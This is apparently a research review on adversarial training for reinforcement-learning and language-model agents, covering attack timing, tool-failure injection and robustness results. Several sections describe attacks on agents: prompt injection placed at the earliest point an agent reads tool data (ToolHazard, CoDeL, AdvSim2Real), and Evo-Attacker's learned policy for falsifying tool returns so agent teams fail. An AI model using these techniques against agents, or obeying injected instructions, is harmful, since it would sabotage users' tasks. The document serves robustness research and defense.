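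Similarly, the attack was slightly stronger on the ten-unit map when it always started with the agent whose disruption would lower the team's estimated value most, but training made teams more robust when the first target was random. The researchers attribute this to the greater variety of situations the teams met in training.

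## Why can a well-timed adversary spoil the training it is meant to improve?

An adversary earns reward when the agent fails, but training is meant to improve the agent. In the StarCraft experiments, teams became less robust when every attack came at the few most damaging steps. A strong adversary can make the task impossible, teach the agent to avoid the goal, keep both sides from converging on a policy, or prepare the agent for situations that will never arise. Good timing increases some of these risks because even a few perturbations can then ruin an episode.

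### The task becomes impossible

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a narrow bridge. On open ground, an adversary can hide nearly everything the agent observes and the agent can still recover, because most nearby positions lead to similar outcomes. If the adversary does the same while the agent is on the bridge, crossing becomes almost impossible, however long the agent trains.

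If another route is only slightly longer, attacks near the bridge teach the agent to take that route. If the bridge is the only way across, the agent never reaches the goal, so it gets no reward to show which of its actions were better.

This happened quickly in a driving test in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2022). The agent had to merge from a ramp onto a highway, while the adversary controlled how aggressively another car accelerated. After about 20 rounds of training, the adversary had learned to block the main lane before the agent could enter it. The agent learned only to drive to the end of the ramp and crash. Even in tests without the adversary, its reward stayed at the lowest possible level for the rest of training.

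Schott and colleagues' remedy is to limit how much of the return the adversary can put out of reach. Let Q_normal be the best expected return after a given action in a given state when there is no attack, and Q_worst the best the agent can get against the strongest allowed adversary. An attack is α-reward-preserving if, for every state and action, a policy adapted to the attack can still get at least

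Q_worst + α(Q_normal − Q_worst)

For example, if the normal return is 100, the worst-case return is 20 and α is 0.6, a return of at least 68 must still be possible under attack. A strong attack can meet this condition on open ground, but only a weak one can on the bridge. The condition covers what an agent could achieve after learning to handle the attack, so an untrained agent may do much worse.

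Large tasks have too many states to calculate these values exactly, so a neural network called a critic estimates them. It predicts the return if the adversary attacks now with a given strength and follows the rule afterwards. A slowly updated copy of the agent stands in for the ideal adapted policy. At each step, the program does the following:

1. Estimate the return with no attacks and with attacks at full strength, and calculate the target between them.
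2. Try 40 strengths, starting at the maximum and reducing each by 25% to get the next. Pick the strongest one for which the predicted return still meets the target.
3. Draw the actual strength at random from an exponential distribution that stays below that limit 99% of the time.
4. Perturb the observation with that strength, in the direction that most reduces the agent's estimated value.

The random draw gives the critic examples of both weak and strong attacks. It also makes most attacks mild, since the average draw is about 22% of the limit. About one draw in a hundred exceeds the limit, so the program enforces the limit only approximately.

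The researchers tested this on the HalfCheetah robot. They took a trained agent, trained it for another 30 million steps under attack and tested it at a range of attack strengths. Agents trained at one constant strength did well at that strength but poorly at much weaker or stronger ones. Training at random strengths gave broader protection. The reward-preserving agent with α = 0.6 did better than the random-strength agents at every strength tested, including zero.

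The results were similar with two other ways of choosing the attack's direction, although agents trained for a particular attack strength sometimes did slightly better at that strength. The evidence covers one robot, three training runs per setting and only attacks on observations.

This rule limits the strength of attacks, not their number, and some perturbations, such as swapping the agent's action, can't be made weaker. If a swap on the bridge would make too much of the return unattainable, the rule forbids it, and an adversary with a fixed number of perturbations would have to use them elsewhere, such as on the approach to the bridge.

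### The agent becomes overcautious

An agent can also learn to avoid a goal it could reach. Schott and colleagues show this on a small grid where the agent gets 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for stepping on certain cells, which end the episode. Without an adversary, the best policy walks to the goal. When a strong adversary can change where each move leads, the best policy avoids the path to the goal. The researchers calculated these policies from a complete model of the grid, so the caution comes from the objective, not from poor learning. With a reward-preserving adversary and α = 0.3, the agent walks to the goal again.

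For example, suppose the walk is worth 1 normally and −0.4 against the strongest adversary, while staying away is worth 0 in both cases. An agent that considers only the worst case stays away. With α = 0.3, the rule guarantees the walk is worth at least 0.7 × (−0.4) + 0.3 × 1 = 0.02, so the agent takes it.

The agent avoids excessive caution by switching to a safer option only if the improvement in the worst case is more than about α/(1 − α) times the loss in the normal case. In the earlier choice between two routes, the long route improves the worst case from 0 to 0.8 but lowers the normal reward from 1 to 0.8, so the agent still takes the long route unless α is above 0.8.

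But the rule stops encouraging safe choices if the adversary is too powerful. If the strongest attack destroys all reward from every state, every option has the same worst case, and the agent prefers the option that is best without an attack. The designer therefore still has to choose a sensible maximum strength for the adversary.

Huang and colleagues control caution through the adversary's reward:

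adversary's reward = −w·R + (1 − w)·V*

Here R is the agent's return and V* is the best return possible under the same conditions. A separately trained helper agent estimates V*. The adversary is a pure opponent when w = 1, but at lower values of w it loses reward if it creates conditions that the helper can't handle either.

In the Lunar Lander test, the adversary delayed the agent's commands by up to ten steps. Agents were robust to delays with w at 0.4 or 0.5, overcautious at 0.6 and 1, and not robust at 0. In the highway test, w = 0.5 kept the task solvable. The agent learned to enter the middle lane and then move straight to the far lane, away from the other car.

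### The agent and the adversary never settle

Even if the task stays solvable, two policies that learn from each other may never converge. Suppose the agent picks a number x, the adversary picks a number y, and the agent's reward is xy. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. The agent moves x in the direction of y to increase the reward, while the adversary moves y in the direction of −x to reduce it. If they take turns making small moves, they circle the equilibrium forever. If they move at the same time with a step size of 0.1, they spiral outwards, and after 1,000 updates they are about 145 times as far from the equilibrium as when they started.

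Researchers often study this problem in linear-quadratic games, where a machine responds linearly to both players and the cost is a quadratic function of its state and the players' actions. These games have exact solutions, so they make a good test for learning algorithms. Kaiqing Zhang, Bin Hu and Tamer Başar found in 2020 that RARL can be unstable even in these games, according to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023).

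An adversary can spoil training by improving too quickly. Suppose each step multiplies a machine's distance from balance by 1.2 − k + l, where k is the strength of the agent's correction and l is the strength of the adversary's push. With k = 0.7 and no push, the distance halves at every step. If the adversary's training raises l to 0.5, the machine never returns to balance, and if l is any higher, the distance grows without limit. The agent's long-run penalty is then infinite, so small changes to its policy may make no measurable difference.

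*Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (2019) tests randomly generated linear quadratic games. In up to 25% of them, the standard learning method would almost surely avoid an equilibrium. In two examples, the players moved away from the equilibrium and settled into a cycle around it. These two games were not exactly zero-sum (one side's gain did not equal the other's loss), so they are not direct evidence about a zero-sum adversary.

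One remedy is to let one player lead and the other respond to each of its moves. Bu (2019), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games*, shows that this kind of learning converges in zero-sum linear quadratic games. Huang and colleagues apply a similar idea to neural networks by accounting for how the adversary's best response would change when they update the agent. On Lunar Lander, this made training steadier than updating the two players in turn. However, it requires second derivatives, and their number grows with the square of the number of policy parameters.

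Reddi and colleagues instead start with a weak adversary and gradually make it more rational. Their method, QARL, gives each of the adversary's actions a probability proportional to exp(−J/τ), where J is the agent's expected return after that action and τ is the temperature. At a very high temperature, the adversary acts almost at random, and lowering the temperature makes the most damaging choice more likely, as in the Wolfpack planner's formula.

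QARL begins with a high temperature and lowers it during training. Each change is limited in size and must keep the agent's expected return above a set threshold.

The table shows results on 15 simulated control tasks, as percentage changes from an agent trained without an adversary. For the middle column, the researchers trained a new adversary against each finished agent. MixedNE-LD adds random noise to the learning updates so that training is less likely to get stuck in poor solutions.

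| Training method | Against a new adversary | With changed physics |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| MixedNE-LD | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| Force rises on a fixed schedule | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force rises as the agent improves | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| Rationality rises as the agent improves (QARL) | +4.2% | +48.7% |

Starting with a weak adversary isn't enough on its own, since both methods that gradually raised the force did worse than RARL against a new adversary. RARL and MixedNE-LD did especially badly on a task with sparse rewards, where the adversary could easily stop the agent from earning any reward. In a maze with a strong crosswind, RARL settled on a poor policy, while a four-legged robot trained with QARL learned to anchor itself with one leg and could resist winds four times as strong as those in training.

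A later comparison is less favorable to QARL. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* reports results for QARL and RARL against new adversaries on four tasks. QARL's average was higher than RARL's on two tasks and lower on the other two, and all the differences were smaller than the variation between training runs.

The same paper identifies another source of instability. Many algorithms train two networks to estimate the agent's future return and use the lower estimate, because a single network tends to overestimate it. Under attack, the two estimates differ more, so the lower one may be much too low. The paper's method, RACER, penalizes large gaps between them. In its tests, a very small penalty improved the average return on all four tasks, but a penalty ten times as large reduced it on all four. A penalty a hundred times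 as large improved it again, so some of these differences may be noise.

### The adversary picks cases that will never occur

An adversary may concentrate on situations that the agent will never meet in practice. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that may try to fetch a bowl from one of three cabinets. The robot doesn't know which cabinet holds the bowl, and it loses reward if it tries and fails. One cabinet is easy to reach, another is harder, and the last is locked. An ordinary adversary puts the bowl in the locked cabinet, so the robot learns not to try. But the robot should try if the bowl will always be somewhere it can reach.

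Their method, FARR, defines a case as feasible if some policy can achieve an expected return of at least λ in it. The adversary gets a large penalty for choosing an infeasible case and its usual reward otherwise. In the bowl example, the adversary now chooses the cabinet that is harder to reach, and the robot learns to always try.

The designer has to choose λ but doesn't need to list the impossible cases, because the program trains a separate agent on each case to find what return is possible. This takes a lot of computation. The program also searches for difficult cases at random, adding three per round. Random search would be a poor way to find good timing, because there are too many possible schedules.

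Another approach rewards the adversary for the agent's regret, which is how far the agent's return falls short of the best possible return. If no policy can do better than the agent, regret is zero and the adversary gets no reward. Huang and colleagues' formula with w = 0.5 gives exactly half the regret.

But the case with the most regret isn't always the one where the agent has the lowest return. Suppose the agent's return is 6 out of a possible 10 in one case and 1 out of a possible 3 in another. The adversary chooses the first case because the regret there is 4, compared with 2 in the second.

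Lanier and colleagues compared these objectives in a small grid world surrounded by lava. The agent can't see the goal and loses 1 point per step, for up to 20 steps, until it finds it. Stepping into lava costs 15 points and ends the episode, even if the goal is there. The researchers set λ at −10, which makes every goal in the lava infeasible.

- **Ordinary adversary:** it always puts the goal in the lava, so the agent learns to jump in immediately instead of wasting time on a search.
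- **Random goals:** most of the possible locations are in the lava, so the agent learns to do the same.
- **Regret:** the adversary chooses mostly safe locations but still uses some in the lava. If the agent searches until time runs out, it scores −20 when it could have scored about −15, so even these hopeless cases produce some regret.
- **FARR:** the adversary chooses safe locations, and the agent achieves the best worst-case return among them.

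In tests on three simulated robots, with three values of λ for each, the adversary chose the distribution of random sideways forces. FARR produced the agents with the highest returns in the worst feasible case. The ordinary adversary consistently made the tasks too hard to learn. Regret-based and random training worked well only at some values of λ, such as the highest one for Hopper.

### How much disturbance trains best

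A well-timed perturbation is more informative because it tests the agent when its decision matters, but it is also more likely to ruin the episode. Suppose an agent always gets past a task's decisive step when undisturbed, but recovers from a perturbation there only 1% of the time. The table shows what to expect from 1,000 training episodes.

| Episodes with a perturbation at the decisive step | Successful recoveries | Episodes that get past the step |
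|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 901 |
| 50% | 5 | 505 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 |

An adversary that always hits the decisive step gives the agent ten times as many successful recoveries to learn from as one that hits it 10% of the time. But the agent then practices the rest of the task in only 10 episodes. If recovery is impossible, the agent never succeeds, and GRPO, for instance, would have nothing to learn from. Perturbing the decisive step in only some episodes lets the agent practice both recovery and the rest of the task.

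Experiments in StarCraft II also favor a moderate amount of disturbance. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026), from the research group that developed the Wolfpack attack, introduces an adversary that splits a team into two groups and disrupts cooperation between them. It blanks out the parts of each unit's observation that reveal most about the other group. At some steps, it also changes the smaller group's actions to weaken their link with the larger group's actions.

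The researchers varied the amount of disturbance during training, then measured how often the team won with one of its units disabled:

- **Observations:** the best setting blanked out eight values for each unit in the other group on a five-unit map, and five on an eight-unit map. Blanking out fewer brought little benefit, and blanking out more made it harder to learn.
- **Frequency of action attacks:** if attacks were too rare, the team became robust more slowly, and if they were too frequent, they disrupted learning. The researchers set the minimum probability at 1/K, where K is the largest number of units the adversary may attack. On the eight-unit map, K was 4 and the minimum was 25% per step.
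- **Number of units attacked:** a maximum of one worked best on the five-unit map, while the eight-unit team could still learn with a maximum of four.

With K = 1, the adversary attacks at every step under the 1/K rule, except in about half of the episodes, when it leaves the whole team alone. Frequent attacks are therefore not harmful in themselves, and how much an adversary can disturb at once also matters. None of these settings is a count budget, so the experiment measures the effect of the amount of disturbance but not of its timing.

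RACER provides more direct evidence about timing. Its adversary receives a penalty when the agent is already in a risky state, such as when a robot's torso is too low. The designer has to specify these warning signs in advance. In a test on a walking robot, attacking less strongly in risky states led to higher and steadier returns than attacking without regard to risk, while attacking more strongly severely destabilized training.

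An adversary with a count budget would tend to save its perturbations for states where one push can make the robot fall. To be useful in training, it may need to leave some episodes undisturbed or attack only when the agent still has a realistic chance of recovering.

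## How have tool failures been introduced into language-model agents so far?

Researchers who train language-model agents to cope with tool failures have mostly introduced the failures at random times. Others insert failures into recorded runs or use a fixed rule to choose where to interfere. One adversary learns when to alter a tool's output, which it can do only a limited number of times, but its developers used it only to attack agents that were already trained.

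### Failures at random moments

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) based the failures in *Agent-Reflex* on real ones. They ran agents on nine public benchmarks and logged 177,700 tool returns, of which 24,510 (about 14%) were errors. They sorted these errors into eight families. The table gives each family's share and a sensible response.

| Family | Share of errors | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
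| Server unavailable | 33.6% | Wait and retry, then try another server |
| No permission or login | 17.9% | Renew the login or ask for access |
| Timeout | 14.7% | Check whether the action took effect, then retry |
| Resource not found | 10.5% | Check the name or search for the item |
| Invalid arguments | 10.2% | Correct the call |
| General execution error | 8.3% | Read the message before deciding |
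| Too many requests | 4.5% | Wait, or combine requests |
| Lost network connection | 0.3% | Treat it as temporary |

Repeating the same call helps with only some of these errors, so an agent can't learn one response for all of them.

The researchers built 557 simulated environments modeled on widely used tool services, with 60 tasks in each. Every tool return has a 20% chance of turning into an error. Under this rate budget, a task with 15 tool calls has three failures on average, and a decisive call is no more likely to fail than a trivial one. The program draws the eight families equally often where the tool allows it, so the agent also practices the rare ones. The researchers keep a perturbed task only if a checker confirms recovery is possible, which avoids the impossible tasks described in the previous section.

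Training then has three stages:

1. **Collect lessons.** Nine language models attempt the tasks. One of the nine, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then compares successful and failed attempts at the same task and writes short guides on how to recover. This produced 1,170 guides.
2. **Imitate recoveries.** Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, receives a guide and either continues a failed attempt from just before the first mistake or starts the task again. In a third variant, a simulated user turns the guide into a correction. The researchers keep the attempts that succeed, remove the guides and train the model to imitate the results, along with its ordinary successes. The full set has 54,000 attempts.
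3. **Practice.** The model trains with a form of GRPO on 2,500 other tasks. Two of the eight attempts in each group face tool failures. The program also rescores the model's choices with the guide in view, and training makes the choices that the guide supports more likely.

On five tool-use benchmarks, this raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 40.2 to 58.6, compared with 53.6 for the best competing model of similar size. The next table shows results on AgentNoiseBench, which adds its own errors and misleading replies to two existing benchmarks, one covering customer service and the other covering services such as food delivery and travel. EnvScaler is a model trained on a wide range of simulated tools without deliberate failures.

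| Agent | Customer service, undisturbed | Customer service, tool noise | Delivery and travel, undisturbed | Delivery and travel, tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.2 | 14.1 | 11.4 | 3.3 |
| EnvScaler | 37.9 | 20.8 | 15.8 | 5.0 |
| Agent-Reflex | 62.1 | 38.4 | 17.5 | 9.4 |

Much of Agent-Reflex's lead under noise comes from being a better agent in general, but it also loses a smaller share of its score, 38% on customer service and 46% on the other benchmark, compared with 46% and 71% for Qwen3-8B. Scoring is stricter under noise, which exaggerates the losses for all three agents.

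Agent-Reflex had its clearest advantage when tool replies were incomplete or misleading, which is surprising because every failure in its training came with an error message. It may have learned to check results in general instead of memorizing responses to particular errors.

When the researchers removed parts of the training one at a time, performance dropped most without the practice in continuing from a mistake. They also varied the share of attempts with tool failures in the third stage and found only minor differences. They didn't compare random failures with failures at chosen moments.

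### How much random failure an agent can learn from

*Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the amount of disturbance as the agent improves. Its method, NoisyAgent, starts with working tools and simulated users who express themselves clearly. It then adds tool errors, truncated or misleading replies, and ambiguous requests to some of the attempts. Whenever the agent's success rate with one type of noise comes within 5 percentage points of its rate without that noise, NoisyAgent makes the noise harder and applies it to more attempts, up to half of the total. The schedule adapts how often tools fail, but the timing of each failure is still random.

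The table shows success rates in percent on food-delivery tasks for different versions of the training, all starting from Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Tested with noise | Tested without noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75 | 13.75 |
| No noise | 16.00 | 21.25 |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25 | 14.75 |
| Noise in some attempts, fixed difficulty | 20.00 | 21.50 |
| Noise in some attempts, rising difficulty | 21.50 | 22.25 |

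An agent trained with noise in every attempt learned very little, and even on noisy tests it did worse than an agent trained without noise. Keeping some attempts undisturbed mattered much more than raising the difficulty gradually.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which tools randomly reported that they were unavailable during training but worked in the final test. Agents tolerated low failure rates, but their results became clearly worse at 10%. The paper attributes this to agents completing fewer tasks when tools fail often, which gives them too little reward to learn from.

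Agent-Reflex has a higher failure rate per tool return, but most of its practice attempts have no failures. A failure rate is therefore a poor measure of how hard the training is unless we also know how many attempts it applies to.

The two methods also differ in how they use GRPO. Suppose six undisturbed attempts succeed and two perturbed ones fail. Dong and colleagues compare all eight with one another, so each success counts as +0.58 and each failure as −1.73, even if the agent responded sensibly to an unlucky error. Chen and colleagues compare perturbed attempts only with other perturbed attempts, so both failures would score zero and the model would learn nothing from them. Separate comparisons avoid penalizing the agent for bad luck, but they need enough perturbed attempts for some to succeed. NoisyAgent makes 64 attempts at each task, compared with eight for Agent-Reflex.

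Agent-Reflex scores higher overall on AgentNoiseBench, at 29.1 compared with 25.9 for NoisyAgent, but NoisyAgent does better on the delivery and travel tasks, at 14.2 compared with 12.3. These scores aren't strictly comparable, because the NoisyAgent figures come from its own paper, which used a less strict measure.

### A count budget with random timing

*Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) trains agents with at most five random tool failures per episode. Until that cap is reached, each tool call has a 40% chance of failing, but the same tool can fail at most twice in a row. Six of the nine kinds of failure, such as timeouts, perturb the dynamics by preventing the tool from running. The other three perturb the observation, because the tool runs but returns partial, outdated or false information.

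At a 40% failure rate, five failures take 12.5 calls on average, or slightly more because of the limit on consecutive failures. The program therefore tends to use up its budget early in a long task.

The researchers also control whether recovery is possible. In some episodes, retrying can work. In others, one tool stays blocked throughout, so the agent has to find another route. In a third group, every route is blocked and the agent should give up. These permanent blocks don't count towards the five failures. The reward gives no credit for giving up correctly, so the agent can't learn from it when to stop.

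The researchers first tested seven models on ten sets of tasks. Tool failures lowered the success rate in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 percentage points. They then trained Qwen3-4B on customer-service tasks and compared this with giving the agent written advice on which tools can replace one another and how often recovery has worked before. The table gives success rates on new tasks, in percent.

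| Agent | Working tools | Random failures |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.3 | 20.1 |
| Trained | 64.5 | 26.4 |
| Untrained, with advice | 65.3 | 36.9 |
| Trained, with advice | 63.9 | 40.8 |

Training helped, but advice helped more. The agent was given the advice during training because it rarely recovered without help and so had few successes to learn from. Advice was most useful for visible errors such as timeouts. When a tool returned false facts, advice alone lowered the success rate from 33.8% to 29.2%, while training and advice together raised it to 39.8%. These results come from a single training run per model.

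Another test changed the cap on failures without retraining the agent. With at most three, five and seven failures, the untrained agent succeeded in 23.9%, 21.6% and 21.9% of tasks, while the trained agent with advice succeeded in 52.2%, 43.8% and 41.8%. Raising the cap made little difference to the untrained agent, perhaps because the first few failures had already ruined most of the tasks it was going to fail. The limit on consecutive failures rose along with the cap, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the total number of failures.

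### Failures written into recorded runs

Researchers can fix the moment of failure in advance when they work from recorded runs. *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) starts with recorded runs from ToolBench, a large collection of tool-use tasks. It inserts failures from seven classes of error, cuts each run off at the first failure and has GPT-5 write a continuation that recovers from it. This produced more than 50,000 examples. A smaller model learns to imitate them, with extra weight on the recovery steps.

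When a tool fails while the finished agent is working, a program also finds the most similar case in a list of about 55 sample failures and gives the agent the matching recovery action. The table shows the percentage of failures from which four models recovered. CRITIC, an earlier method in which a model corrects its own work using outside feedback, could look up recovery instructions 70% of the time in this test.

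| Model | Untrained | CRITIC | PALADIN without the list | PALADIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 23.8 | 76.3 | 61.4 | 89.7 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 37.7 | 81.7 | 73.3 | 94.7 |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9 | 89.9 | 81.2 | 96.1 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 21.8 | 63.4 | 48.6 | 79.8 |

Without the list, training on recorded failures still raised the recovery rate by 27 to 38 percentage points, but PALADIN did worse than CRITIC on all four models. The list therefore accounts for PALADIN's lead. GPT-5 wrote the recoveries, simulated the tools and graded the results, so a high score may partly reflect how closely an agent imitates GPT-5.

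When an agent learns from recorded tool failures, each failure comes at the same point however much the agent has improved, and the agent never has to deal with the consequences of its own wrong response. Some tests use an even simpler rule. According to *Bench2Robust*, the RobustBench-TC benchmark tests tool failures by making the agent's first tool call fail.

### Adapting the tasks, or choosing the earliest point

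*SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent's mistakes to choose its next training tasks. One language model reads the agent's failed attempts to find recurring mistakes, such as picking the wrong version of a product. Another writes new tasks likely to bring out the same mistakes. It first finds a sequence of tool calls that works, then writes a customer request that this sequence would fulfill, so every task has a solution. The agent trains on these tasks with GRPO, and the cycle repeats. The first model also reads successful attempts, so that the second doesn't keep writing tasks the agent has mastered.

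SENTINEL adapts training tasks to the agent's weaknesses. On retail customer-service tasks, this raised the success rate of a 4-billion-parameter model from 66.4% to 74.9%, a larger gain than training on general synthetic tasks produced. The tools work normally throughout, so there are no failures for SENTINEL to time.

In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) choose where in a run to attempt prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to the agent in data that a tool returns, such as an email. Their program observes the agent completing a task undisturbed and notes the points where hidden text could reach it. It then prioritizes the points that the agent reaches earliest.

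The researchers support this order by comparing the earliest point, the second earliest and a random one. With the same style of hidden instruction, attacks succeeded more often when the agent encountered the instruction earlier. They don't test why. One possible reason is that the instruction stays in the text the model reads at every later step, so an earlier instruction has more chances to influence the model.

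A tool failure doesn't have this advantage. If a search fails at the start of a task, the agent may lose only the time it takes to repeat it, while a payment that fails at the end can undo all the earlier work. The ranking also comes from an undisturbed run, so it can't account for what the agent does after an attack begins.

Mou and colleagues also used these environments for training, rewarding the agent for completing the user's task and penalizing it for following the hidden instructions. On a separate benchmark, AgentDojo, this training reduced the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-8B from 29% to 18%. The program had prepared the attacks before reinforcement learning started, so the agent didn't face an adversary that kept learning.

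### An adversary that learns when to alter a tool's output

The closest example of learned timing is the adversary in *Evo-Attacker* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which was trained to make teams of language-model agents fail. It can see and alter what tools return to one member of the team, but it can't read the team's messages. It can alter at most B returns per task (B was 3 in the main tests). Like the antagonist attack on game-playing agents, it is a learned policy that can intervene only a limited number of times, but here the policy is a language model, Qwen3-8B.

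At each turn, the adversary searches a memory of successful attacks for similar situations and judges whether this is a good moment to act. It can then alter what a tool returns, search the memory again, or leave everything unchanged to save its budget.

The adversary trains with GRPO on groups of eight attempts. It gets a reward of 1 if the team fails at the task, and a penalty for badly formatted output or exceeding the budget. Every decision in an attempt receives the same credit, which adds the kind of noise that also makes timing hard to learn in driving simulators. The paper defines the adversary's input as the task, the current tool calls and the history of earlier ones. It doesn't list the remaining budget separately, although the optimal decision depends on it.

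The agents under attack used Qwen3-14B and didn't learn during the experiment. The table gives scores out of 100, averaged over two benchmarks per type of task and three ways of organizing the team. It also shows results with parts of the adversary removed.

| Adversary | Coding | Research | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 | 58.7 | 48.3 |
| Complete | 40.9 | 40.1 | 26.0 |
| Without the step that judges whether to act | 49.9 | 47.2 | 32.9 |
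| Without the memory of past attacks | 52.5 | 50.3 | 34.4 |
| Without training | 55.2 | 51.0 | 36.9 |

The complete adversary lowered scores by 19 to 27 points while altering at most three returns. Hierarchical teams lost 20 points on average, slightly less than teams that worked as equals (23) or in a chain (24).

Without the judging step, the adversary did 31% to 38% less damage. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the adversary wasting its budget on unimportant turns. But the judging step also checks whether a remembered attack suits the current situation and can trigger another search, so better timing may account for only part of the difference. A comparison with an adversary that made the same kinds of alterations at random turns would isolate the effect of timing. The paper's competing attacks don't isolate it because they also alter the returns in different ways.

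Damage increased as the budget rose from 1 to 5 on one research benchmark and one shopping benchmark, especially on the research tasks. These tasks involve long chains of tool calls, and a single altered return is often not enough to make the whole team fail.

A more capable model may not need training to be an effective adversary. GPT-4o-mini, given the same memory and instructions but no training, lowered scores on web tasks by 23.5 points, compared with 22.3 for the trained adversary. But on research tasks it lowered scores by only 14.4 points, compared with 18.6 for the trained adversary.

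### Has anyone trained an agent against learned timing?

Several studies train an agent while its adversary also adapts, but they concern prompt injection. In *CoER* (2026), the attacker first learns to imitate successful multi-turn attacks by stronger models, then the attacker and agent each train against current and earlier versions of the other. In *AdvSim2Real* (2026), the adversary plans its attack on a web agent from the first page of the task, so during training it can't see how the agent acts before choosing the attack. It gets no reward for tasks that the agent always solves or never solves, which discourages it from making tasks impossible. The study doesn't measure how much this rule contributes.

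*CoDeL* (2026) comes closer because its adversary can choose when to interfere. For each task, a tree search tries different attacks, varying choices such as the turn at which to inject the hidden instruction, and explores the promising ones further. The agent trains as the attacks evolve. However, the adversary chooses the turn by search instead of learning a timing policy, and the tools don't fail.

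Four searches of the preprint server arXiv on December 6, 2026 found no study that trains a language-model agent against an adversary that learns when to cause a limited number of tool failures. The searches didn't cover company reports or the wider web, so unpublished or commercial work of this kind may exist. Published methods have parts of this combination. Evo-Attacker learns when to use a limited number of attacks, but it doesn't train the agents it attacks. Bench2Robust does train agents, using a limited number of failures that occur at random times.

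## What would an adversary that times tool failures during training need?

The adversary would need to see each tool call before the agent gets the reply, and to track how many failures it has left. It would also need a reward that steers it away from failures no agent could recover from. The complete design is an inference from studies of its parts, and the worked examples use invented numbers.

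### The decision at each tool call

An adversary in a game can act at every time step. Here it acts only when the agent uses a tool:

1. The agent writes a tool call.
2. The adversary reads the transcript, the pending call and its remaining budget. It lets the call through or picks a way for it to fail.
3. The program runs the call or produces the failure. Each failure lowers the remaining budget by one.
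4. The reply joins the transcript, and the agent continues.

The episode ends when the agent finishes or reaches a limit on calls, and a checker marks the result 1 for success or 0 for failure.

Let h stand for the transcript, including the pending call, together with the condition of the files and systems. If the agent is fixed and the adversary has k failures left, the agent's chance of success against the best adversary is

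W(h, k) = min{ N(h, k), min over f of P_f(h, k − 1) }

N is the chance of success if the call goes through, and P_f is the chance of success if it fails in way f. This is the earlier recursion with the chance of success in place of the return, so the same threshold rule applies.

A computer can't fill in a table of W because almost every transcript is unique. It could instead save the state of the systems at each call and try every option from there. But with 20 calls, four options (three kinds of failure, or no failure) and eight continuations per option, that takes 20 × 4 × 8 = 640 partial runs for a single attempt. Each estimate would still have a standard error of up to 0.18. A learned timing policy would avoid this work by generalizing from similar transcripts.

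The designer also has to decide what each failure does to the systems behind the tool:

- **The tool never ran.** The agent gets an error and can safely try again.
- **The tool ran, but the reply is false.** The agent gets, say, an outdated price.
- **The tool ran, but the reply reports an error.** A payment goes through and the agent sees a timeout, so a second attempt pays twice.

Chen and colleagues use only the first two kinds in *Bench2Robust*. An agent trained on these may learn to retry immediately after every error, which is the wrong response to the third kind.

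### How much of this researchers have tested

Yan and colleagues tested the adversary's side of the process, but against agents that don't learn. *AdvSim2Real* comes closer to testing both sides, although its adversary plants misleading text in web pages, at most once per episode, instead of making tools fail.

During training, the program saves several undisturbed runs of each task. The adversary proposes a text and a step at which to insert it. The program then replays each saved run up to that step, inserts the text and lets the agent continue. The adversary is rewarded only if a run that had succeeded now fails, so it isn't rewarded for mistakes the agent would have made anyway.

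In the tests, the adversary watched the agent and chose at each step whether to act or wait. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. Kimi-K3 is a general-purpose model that was not used in the training.

| Agent | No adversary | Adversaries from training | Kimi-K3 as adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74.9 | 48.1 | 23.0 |
| Trained | 81.3 | 57.5 | 30.7 |

The agent became more robust even to an unfamiliar adversary, but most of the gain in the middle column came from training on undisturbed tasks, which raised the figure to 54.3%. Training against the adversary added another 3.1 points.

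Kimi-K3 also did far more damage than the adversaries trained for the task. It acted in at least 95% of episodes, compared with 67% to 81% for the others, so it may have done more damage because it used its one chance more often rather than at better moments.

### Retries and memory

A failed tool call often leads to another call, so failures make an episode longer. In Chen and colleagues' NoisyAgent experiments, untrained Qwen3-8B made 7.1 tool calls per customer-service task under ideal conditions and 13.9 under noise. Their training reduced the number under noise to 11.4.

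Under a rate budget, retries can fail too. Suppose an agent needs ten successful calls, retries each one until it works, and every call has a 40% chance of failing. It makes 16.7 calls on average, and 6.7 of them fail. Under a count budget of five failures, it needs at most 15 calls.

*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) points out that longer tasks also have more failures under a rate budget. At a failure rate of 10% per call, at least one call fails in 41% of five-call tasks and 88% of 20-call tasks.

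If the program limits the number of calls, an adversary can win just by using up the agent's allowance. One remedy would be to raise the limit by one call for each failure the adversary causes. *Bench2Robust* has a related problem, because it reduces the reward for completing a task by 0.02 for every step beyond the twelfth, down to a minimum of 0.3, so an agent can lose reward for a sensible retry.

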